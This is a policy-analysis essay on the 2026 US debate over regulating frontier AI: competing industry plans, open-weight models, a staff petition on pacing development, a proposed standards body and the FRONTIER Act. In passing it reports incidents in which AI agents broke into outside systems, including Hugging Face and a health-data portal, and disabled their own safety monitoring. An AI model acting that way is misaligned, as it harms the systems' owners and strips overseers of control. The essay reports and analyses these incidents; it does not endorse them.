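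The best reason for a veto is that the developer would bear only part of the damage. As an invented example, suppose a month's delay would cost the developer $100 million, and releasing the model now carries a one-in-five chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so waiting is worthwhile if nobody else loses much from the delay. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $20 million, and it will release the model. Publishing the test result would change its decision only if publicity raised its share of the damage above half. The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

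However, the delay may hurt other people, because grid operators could use the same model to find weaknesses before attackers do. Officials would also be biased towards delay. They would take the blame for an attack that followed an approval, while hardly anyone would notice the flaws that operators missed because the model was late. A government with a veto would therefore probably use it too often for moderate risks, which is a good argument for limiting the power to catastrophic ones, as Amodei does.

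Both sides can cite the events of June. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay written after officials restricted GPT-5.6, argues that Trump's supposedly voluntary June order had become compulsory licensing in practice. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. An opponent of the veto can fairly ask why anyone would give more power to a government that behaved like this. But the government had blocked Anthropic's models without a new law. If no law is passed, officials could still intervene in release decisions, but without published rules, which seems worse for developers as well as the public.

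Supervision has a different advantage. A president who dislikes a company can easily delay a decision about one model, but would find it harder to change a pass mark that applies to every developer. A separate body could also hire people at industry salaries and replace its tests every few months. Officials would check that the system was fair without judging each model themselves. This works only if the pass mark is clear and someone other than the developers sets it, and Hassabis has settled neither point.

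OpenAI's position is strongest while the tests are still poor. If testers often raise false alarms, a veto would cause a delay each time, whereas other researchers could help settle whether a published finding is right. Developers may also be more open with a tester that cannot punish them. But Khan, who analysed the blueprint in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup*, notes that the test "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so an agency without enough staff would provide neither a barrier nor much information.

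The argument from poor tests is about timing, and all three plans allow for a gentle start. Hassabis begins with voluntary reviews, Anthropic lets Congress begin with lighter enforcement, and OpenAI would add to CAISI's duties gradually. The plans differ more on the final stage. Hassabis describes one in which a failed test keeps a model off the market. Anthropic says there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous models and leaves the choice of method to Congress. OpenAI writes that CAISI should have "the ability to take on new responsibilities", which leaves room for a veto later, but it describes only an advisory role.

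Both companies asked for stronger controls later in the year. In September, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop". According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei suggested on 30 November that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. His reason was that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". That is a better argument against OpenAI's June blueprint than against Hassabis's plan, which would also end in a legal requirement.

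### Why the labels exaggerate the distance

The three labels concern partly different issues. The FAA comparison is about what must happen before a product goes on sale, the FINRA comparison is about who should run and pay for the regulator, and the IAEA comparison is about how countries should deal with one another. A government could adopt all three ideas without contradiction. Aviation, which Altman cited as one of his models, already combines national certification with international standards.

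In an AI version, an industry-funded body could design the tests and run them on every frontier model. CAISI would supervise that body and could block a model that failed. Altman's forum would agree on common standards, so that a model tested in one member country would not need completely new tests in another. Amodei already accepts private evaluators if the government authorises and inspects them, and he wants the members of his coalition to adopt compatible rules. Hassabis calls his American body a starting point for shared international standards. Lehane called Hassabis's ideas thoughtful and wrote that federal legislation would provide "a strong foundation" for the forum Altman had proposed.

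Combining the parts would take some work. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards, so they would reserve seats on it for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. That would make the body's certificates easier to use in Altman's forum, though foreign members could hardly take part in the most secret tests.

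Some differences would remain under any such arrangement. OpenAI's blueprint conflicts with a mature version of Hassabis's plan on whether a developer may release a model that has failed. If Congress passed a federal law weaker than Anthropic's framework, it would also have to choose between letting that law replace the states' rules, as OpenAI would, and keeping those rules, as Anthropic would.

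The plans also differ on China, although Axios counted American leadership as a point of agreement. Amodei's coalition would begin with democracies and deny advanced chips to their adversaries. In May, OpenAI had supported an American-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. It would be harder to get China to accept a forum's safety rules if the forum's members were also trying to cut off China's supply of chips. Anthropic later allowed for some negotiation, and by November its proposals included a treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement. Pielemeier and colleagues liken the treaty to SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

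## Late July and August: supporters, critics and rival proposals

Within a week of 14 July, several leaders of rival AI companies had praised Hassabis's plan, as had David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation. Most of the praise was vague. By the end of the month, many of the same people were arguing about whether the US government should restrict powerful models that anyone can download, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked the government to prepare for a possible slowdown.

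### What Hassabis's supporters endorsed

Altman called the plan "thoughtful". Elon Musk used the same word and added that it was "certainly a good starting point for discussions", according to Kahn. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "important", The Information reported, and The Next Web quoted him describing the goal as "a frontier ecosystem that promotes innovation and choice". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, also backed the idea, as did Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block. In the remarks that reporters quoted, none of them promised to accept the plan's later stage, in which a failed test would keep a model off the American market.

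Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent", Axios reported. He wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and help develop standards for policymakers. Anthropic had already asked for outside testing in June.

Sacks liked Hassabis's essay for a different reason. He thought an industry body would be better than direct government regulation of frontier models, whereas Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block them. Both men could support the essay because Hassabis had not settled how much power the government would have over the new body.

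Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) attributes the support for Hassabis's plan to Hassabis himself. He has a Nobel Prize, lives in London and has mostly stayed out of Silicon Valley's feuds, while critics portray Altman as a mercenary and Amodei as a scaremonger. These differences probably helped the plan win support, but so did the lack of a date for its compulsory stage.

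People outside the industry were less supportive. Kahn quotes two analysts, Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner, who said that "self-regulation is not viable", and Carmi Levy, who called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap".

### Would the rules shut out smaller rivals?

Sacks was much less friendly to Anthropic. While he was the White House's AI adviser, he had accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He repeated the charge in August. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, similarly predicts that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Critics can make the same argument against all three plans:

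1. Testing and certification have fixed costs, which are much the same for a small developer as for a large one.
2. Large developers can afford those costs and their smaller rivals cannot.
3. Large developers help write the tests, because they employ most of the experts.
4. They will favour tests that suit their own models and procedures.

If all four claims are true, rules meant to make AI safer will also protect the largest companies from competition.

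The claim about fixed costs is probably right. A regulated developer needs lawyers, security staff and people who can deal with officials, and Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have them. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year, a figure invented for illustration. That is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. It is about 0.03% for Anthropic, whose annual revenue was running at $65 billion in August, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

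There is some evidence from other industries that regulation can favour large firms. After the EU's general data-protection law took effect in 2018, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, because websites tended to drop the smaller ones. But that law covers small companies too, whereas the AI plans would exempt most of them.

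Kahn offers a more encouraging example. He accepts that restaurant chains handle regulation more easily than family restaurants do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited because someone can open a restaurant with a modest loan, while a new frontier developer must spend a fortune on computing power before it has anything to sell.

That expense also weakens the claim that rivals could not afford the tests, because testing a model costs much less than training one. Companies well behind the frontier would mostly be exempt. In a post on X on 15 August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He gave California's SB 53 as an example and said it completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. That is an exaggeration, because the law exempts them only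 from its heaviest duties, but Anthropic's own framework does have a full exemption.

An exemption is less useful to a company that is catching up, because it would face the full cost of compliance for the first time just as it became a serious competitor. Amodei says the testing process Anthropic has recommended to the government would be more rigorous at the frontier than behind it, which would make the change less abrupt. The company would still need to hire compliance staff years after its larger rivals had hired theirs.

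Exempting small companies also doesn't change who writes the tests. Hassabis proposes a board with a majority of independent members, who could reject a test that unfairly favoured Google, but they might not recognise one if the developers had supplied most of the technical advice. Government testers would be a better safeguard because they have no model to sell. If Congress funded them, as OpenAI proposes for CAISI, public money would also cover part of the fixed cost. But CAISI would still depend on developers' help with its methods, and Kahn reported in July that observers believed it had lost influence in power struggles within the administration.

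Amodei also argues that fair institutions can spread power more widely. He compares them to courts, which may feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. In his view, AI concentrates power even without regulation, because models improve as developers spend more on computing. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) summarises his argument that open-weight models merely shift some of that power to whoever has the most chips. Amodei is right that computing power is the larger barrier, but badly designed rules could still raise it.

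Regulatory capture seems most dangerous for companies just reaching the frontier and for developers who give their models away. Developers who release their weights for free earn nothing directly from downloads, so they have less money to pay for tests. They also may be unable to follow rules that assume they can monitor their users.

### The open-weight letter and Amodei's reply

The argument about free models became urgent on 16 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that people see). Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Reports soon followed, according to PPC Land, that parts of the Trump administration were considering restricting Chinese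 models.

On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, while *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign.

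Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes a mostly economic case. It argues that start-ups and universities can build on a downloaded model without training their own or paying frontier-model prices, and that businesses can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories also argue that openness improves security because more people can look for flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

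They had a good recent example in Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July. Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese model to fight the attack because the guardrails on American models got in the way, according to a headline in Kahn's July newsletter.

The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they still want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product its maker can withdraw, but poor for a model that will remain available after the harm has been demonstrated. Many of the signatories also had a commercial interest. Nvidia and AMD, for instance, sell the chips that people need to run downloaded models. Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter did not ask them to release their own best models.

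Anthropic published Amodei's reply on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop the people he worried about, who were unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

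His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, then use it for military dominance or repression. Whether that government publishes the weights hardly matters, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services. His second fear is that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. Openness does matter here, because developers have great difficulty adding guardrails to a downloaded model or monitoring its use.

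Amodei asked for three measures instead of a ban:

- **Chips.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
- **Distillation.** It should deter industrial-scale efforts to train Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets companies partly evade the chip controls.
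- **Testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Amodei's demand for testing went further than his company's June framework, which did not require an outside test before release and had no separate rules for open-weight models. But he did not say who would run the tests or which results would stop a release. He also wrote that testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, since China would suffer from a pandemic too, though it may be less willing to cooperate with a government that is trying to cut off its chip supply.

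Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights increase access and competition, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when it goes well. Amodei thinks tests before release should settle such disputes, but they can settle only part of this one. A test can show whether a model helps design a virus, but whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on how quickly a country can make vaccines or repair its software.

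### Zuckerberg's case for spreading the technology

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published his own answer, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July. He wrote that the main question about superintelligence was whether a few institutions would control it or everyone would have it. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed* quotes his objection to the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power".

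None of the three plans proposes that, since all three would leave several companies competing to sell frontier models. But a government that could decide which models reached the public would have considerable power, and events in June had shown how it might use that power.

He expanded the argument to 6,500 words on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. Likewise, he argues that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their own systems.

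The argument works best where attack and defence require similar skills, as they often do in software, but badly for biology, because a person with a brilliant AI biologist still can't vaccinate a city. Zuckerberg partly recognises this. In July he said governments and other institutions should coordinate on biological risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In August he proposed controls on dangerous physical materials and faster approval of new treatments. He would change Meta's approach to biological risk if harmful examples began to appear, but that could be far too late in a pandemic.

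Zuckerberg opposes a fixed period of government review, warning that delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models pull ahead. He proposes that developers instead give the government intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, and lend it engineers to help repair critical systems. Officials would see a model earlier than under Hassabis's plan, and they might notice a danger that arose inside the company. But a checkpoint can be much less capable than the finished model, so they would need to test that too. Zuckerberg's plan would not give them the power to stop a release if they found something alarming.

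He would give that role to Meta's independent directors, who would approve the company's safety criteria and check each release against them. He suggests that other companies do the same and that an industry-wide version might help. But Meta's board is a weak check on him, because he controls the company and so can choose its directors.

In *Manifesto Destiny*, a sympathetic assessment for the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) also doubts that Meta will keep its promises. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies but later stopped, and the Oversight Board it created to review decisions about users' posts has largely fallen short of expectations. Meta did back its support for openness by announcing that it would publish the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

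### Testing a model that nobody can recall

When Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic switched the model off, trained a new classifier and put it back online. Moonshot could not do the same for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, once people had downloaded it, so a regulator who wrongly approved such a model could not correct the mistake.

The test for an open model also has to measure something different. A closed model may be able to explain how to attack a power grid and still be reasonably safe, if its developer blocks dangerous requests and bans suspicious users. Anyone who has an open model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing such requests, and nobody monitors the conversations. Testers would therefore need to remove the safeguards, retrain the model as an attacker might, and judge what it could do afterwards. The same model could reasonably pass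 as an online service but fail as a download. Amodei and Hassabis say the rules should cover open and closed models alike, but they cannot sensibly mean that both should face the same test.

People will also keep improving a downloaded model for years, using better software and training methods than existed when it was tested. A regulator would have to leave a margin for these improvements, and nobody knows how large it should be. One practical compromise is to offer a model only as an online service for several months, then publish the weights if nothing serious goes wrong. The developer could see how people tried to misuse the model and respond before releasing the weights. This would delay open releases without banning them.

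Supporters of openness can fairly reply that a regulator should compare each model with those already available. If Kimi K3 can do everything a new American model can, blocking the American one protects almost nobody. But if each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last, developers could eventually release a very dangerous model without ever failing the test. A fixed limit on the most dangerous abilities, especially in biology, would prevent this.

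A release test works for foreign open-weight models only if the developer's own government enforces it. No American test could stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. At most, the US government could keep American companies from offering the model, which by Amodei's argument would do little to stop attackers.

### The employees' petition

Release tests, however good, take place after the developer has built the model. On 28 July, the day of Zuckerberg's article, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition about the development stage. "Pacing the Frontier" warns that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

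The employees' one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that the employees are asking for preparation for a possible slowdown, not an immediate one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

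*Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) recorded 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate from that evening that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the signatories include many of the people who direct the research.

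Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* says he wants the government to hold the tools and make the decisions. OpenAI had joined the open-weight letter a few days before the petition appeared, and Axios describes Altman as trying to take both sides of the divide.

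The timing was connected to OpenAI's recent disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face. By the end of the month, Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A rule about public release would not have prevented either company's incidents. The three plans deal with dangers inside companies mainly through reports, assessments and, in Hassabis's case, a single clause about coordinating a slowdown. The employees asked Washington for less than any of the plans did, but their request concerned a problem that the plans had barely begun to solve.

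Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the petition far too mild. The signatories wrote that a better future was "not guaranteed", although many experts think AI has a substantial chance of destroying civilisation. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed in the same way about a bridge, it would be closed immediately. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could restrain a superintelligent machine that was improving itself.

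Mowshowitz agrees that the petition understates the risks but defends the wording, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. He has a point, since people who disagree about the danger can still agree to prepare for it. The drawback of this broad appeal is that the petition names no agency, budget or deadline, and Washington could satisfy it by funding a few research projects.

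In Gottheimer (2026), *STATEMENT*, published on 4 August, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House, supported the petition but went further, calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

The signatories also did not say whose development would slow. Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic would prefer to limit the pace of the very best models but not of those catching up. This would help smaller competitors and answer part of the charge of regulatory capture. But the developers catching up would soon reach the frontier, and the limit would then have to cover them too. If some of them were in China, the arrangement would fail unless China had agreed to it by then.

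### Sacks's "DMV for AI"

Sacks thought the plans asked for too much. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", and complained about efforts to have federal agencies approve models before release. His argument with Amodei resumed in August, after the investor Gavin Baker spoke on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Amodei defended his views on regulation in his post of 15 August.

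Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI". Departments of motor vehicles, the state offices where Americans get driving licences, are notorious for long waits. He predicted that models would be held up waiting for testing and approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. In his view, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

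Kahn answered in his August newsletter with examples from other regulated industries. He repeated the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, which Kahn thinks is still true of federal law. He argued that food safety rules may close some restaurants but leave the public better off. He added that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that regulation is not the main reason a few companies dominate the car industry.

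Kahn points out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. The United States also won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. These are good answers to the claim that safety rules ruin an industry, but they don't show that a queue would be harmless. A restaurant that opens a month late doesn't lose customers to a restaurant in China, whereas Zuckerberg argues that even a two-month lead in AI is extremely valuable.

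The harm from a queue would depend on what has to wait. A developer that held back a finished model for 30 days would lose sales and user feedback, but its researchers could use the model and keep working on the next one. The country's technical lead would therefore shrink by much less than a month. A six-month backlog would be far more serious, and an understaffed agency could easily create one.

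Sacks's criticism applies to some of the proposals more than others. No queue could form under OpenAI's blueprint, because it lets a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline. Anthropic's June framework would not create a queue either, because it does not make developers wait for approval before release. The mandatory tests Amodei requested on 27 July could create one, as could the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, which Sacks had praised. An industry body with too few testers would delay models as much as a government agency with the same shortage.

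Amodei had meanwhile moved closer to what Sacks said he preferred. In the same post, he supported a body like the one Hassabis had proposed and the administration's reported plan to test frontier models before release, though he wanted to see the details. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the resulting unpublished framework voluntary "in name only". If so, American developers already had to wait for official approval.

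## September to December: an industry standards body and bills in Congress

While Sacks and Amodei argued in August, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already trying to set up an organisation based on Hassabis's plan. Their representatives had met regularly since July, according to Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026). By late September the companies had given up on the federal supervision Hassabis wanted. Meanwhile, members of the House were promoting a bill to give the Commerce Department emergency powers over AI models, and Anthropic was circulating a weaker bill of its own. By the end of November Amodei was asking for government control over the training of AI models as well as their release.

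### Resignations and incidents

In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote on 14 September that AI could "kill us all" and that time to prevent this might be running out. Amodei called for slower AI development in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Straits Times reports that Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the idea.

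More incidents involving OpenAI's agents added to the alarm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an agent broke into a portal for Australian health insurance data in June, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. In October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A test before public release would have come too late to prevent these incidents, as with July's attack on Hugging Face.

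### A standards body without federal supervision

The three companies had first wanted a partnership with the government. The White House drafted an executive order to create a supervised body, but it did not win enough support within the administration, and officials had effectively shelved it by the end of the summer. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

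On 14 September CNN reported that the companies were in talks. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modelled on FINRA, and credited Hassabis with the idea. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, so Hassabis's target of having the body running "before year-end" was already in doubt.

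The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said what it could do to a developer that broke its rules. In late September it was still a working group looking for a chief executive. Sina reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June.

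Unlike FINRA, the authority would not have compulsory membership or a government supervisor. A developer that disliked a test result could ignore it or leave the authority. Publishing the result might embarrass the developer, but OpenAI's blueprint would do that too, with a government tester. The authority is therefore close to the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, but without the agency that was later supposed to make the tests compulsory.

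The companies could still achieve something useful this way. They already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The forum set up a safety fund of more than $10 million. According to Sina, the new authority would focus on tests and audits rather than general principles. If it produced good tests, Congress could later make them compulsory, as it did with the power industry's voluntary standards.

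Hassabis had wanted his standards body to be able to arrange a coordinated slowdown. Without the government involved, that slowdown would also carry more antitrust risk, because no agency order would back it.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate". His criticism is stronger against the new authority than against Hassabis's original proposal, which included a government supervisor to hear complaints from companies like Cohere. Hassabis's partners would also have to accept his idea of a mostly independent board. Because Meta was hostile too, the authority risked including only three companies.

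*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk instead wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies to test each other's models before release. Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate what they find. American officials would also be unlikely to let a Chinese company examine an unreleased American model.

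Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" unless other rules support them. She wants agreed methods of measurement, a way to tell the right people when a model fails, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. An industry body could provide the first two. It could also make the duty a condition of membership, but only a law would bind developers that didn't join.

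### The FRONTIER Act

The House already had a bill that would create such duties. On 23 July Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam also sponsored it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

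House leaders sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It was one of dozens of AI bills that members had introduced in the two chambers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved eleven over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

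The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do and divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it. The financial thresholds cover a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Which developers | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
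| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had raised and spent many billions but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Anthropic's June framework would cover that laboratory, because meeting any one of its financial tests is enough.

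U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the detailed rules. This official could raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them. That seems backwards for computing power, because more efficient training could put dangerous models below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it.

### Licensed verifiers and what counts as safe enough

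As in Illinois, a company could pass the annual audit with a weak framework. To address this, the bill would have the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would also require the very large developers to have an "independent verification organisation" judge whether their precautions were good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval. The under secretary would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer had failed to act.

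This is a clever answer to evaluator shopping. A lenient verifier might still attract more customers, but it would risk losing its whole business if one of their models failed. One weakness is that the penalty applies only after someone discovers the failure. Verifiers might also protect themselves by recommending so many remedies that developers couldn't tell which ones mattered.

The bill also sets a pass mark, which Hassabis's essay lacked. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This standard could be very permissive. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits but had a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $20 billion, so the model would pass, although few people would knowingly accept that risk. The developer, which has the sales forecasts,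 would also supply most of the estimates of the benefits. A limit on the probability of catastrophe, whatever the benefits, would be safer and probably easier to check.

### Emergency orders from the commerce secretary

The bill's strongest power belongs to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the process:

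1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary must make a fresh finding to renew it.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

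Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions under which it would end. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violations would be crimes.

Most of this answers the complaints about how the government treated Fable 5 in June. The sponsors also make these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June, Lutnick could not have used an export-control letter for that purpose. He might still have tried by saying he wanted to keep the technology from foreign military-intelligence users, which was the main reason he gave in the letter.

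The secretary's power would cover more of a company's activity than anything in the three summer plans, because it includes development and internal use. It would apply to an agent that escaped its developer's control during a test. But the bill doesn't require a model to pass an outside test before release. The secretary would have to determine that there was an emergency, and it may be difficult to prove in court that a risk is "imminent". A model that can help design a pathogen might be dangerous for years before anyone plans an attack with it. Officials could argue that release itself makes the risk imminent, and the developer would presumably reply that no attack was expected soon.

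The political appointee who runs the Commerce Department would make the decision, and it is reasonable to worry about that after what happened in June. The hearing and the courts limit the damage from a bad order, but a wrongful 45-day suspension could still cost a company a great deal. A slower process would protect developers better but leave the public less protected.

### State laws and OpenAI's partial support

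The bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aim this ban at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could keep their general laws, rules protecting children and rules for companies that use AI. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal disclosure and verification rules, so states would lose more of their power to write rules than to enforce them.

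Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a safety framework, and the under secretary would have 180 days to write the verifier rules. If the limit on states took effect immediately, it would create the same gap in protection that Khan had warned about in OpenAI's blueprint.

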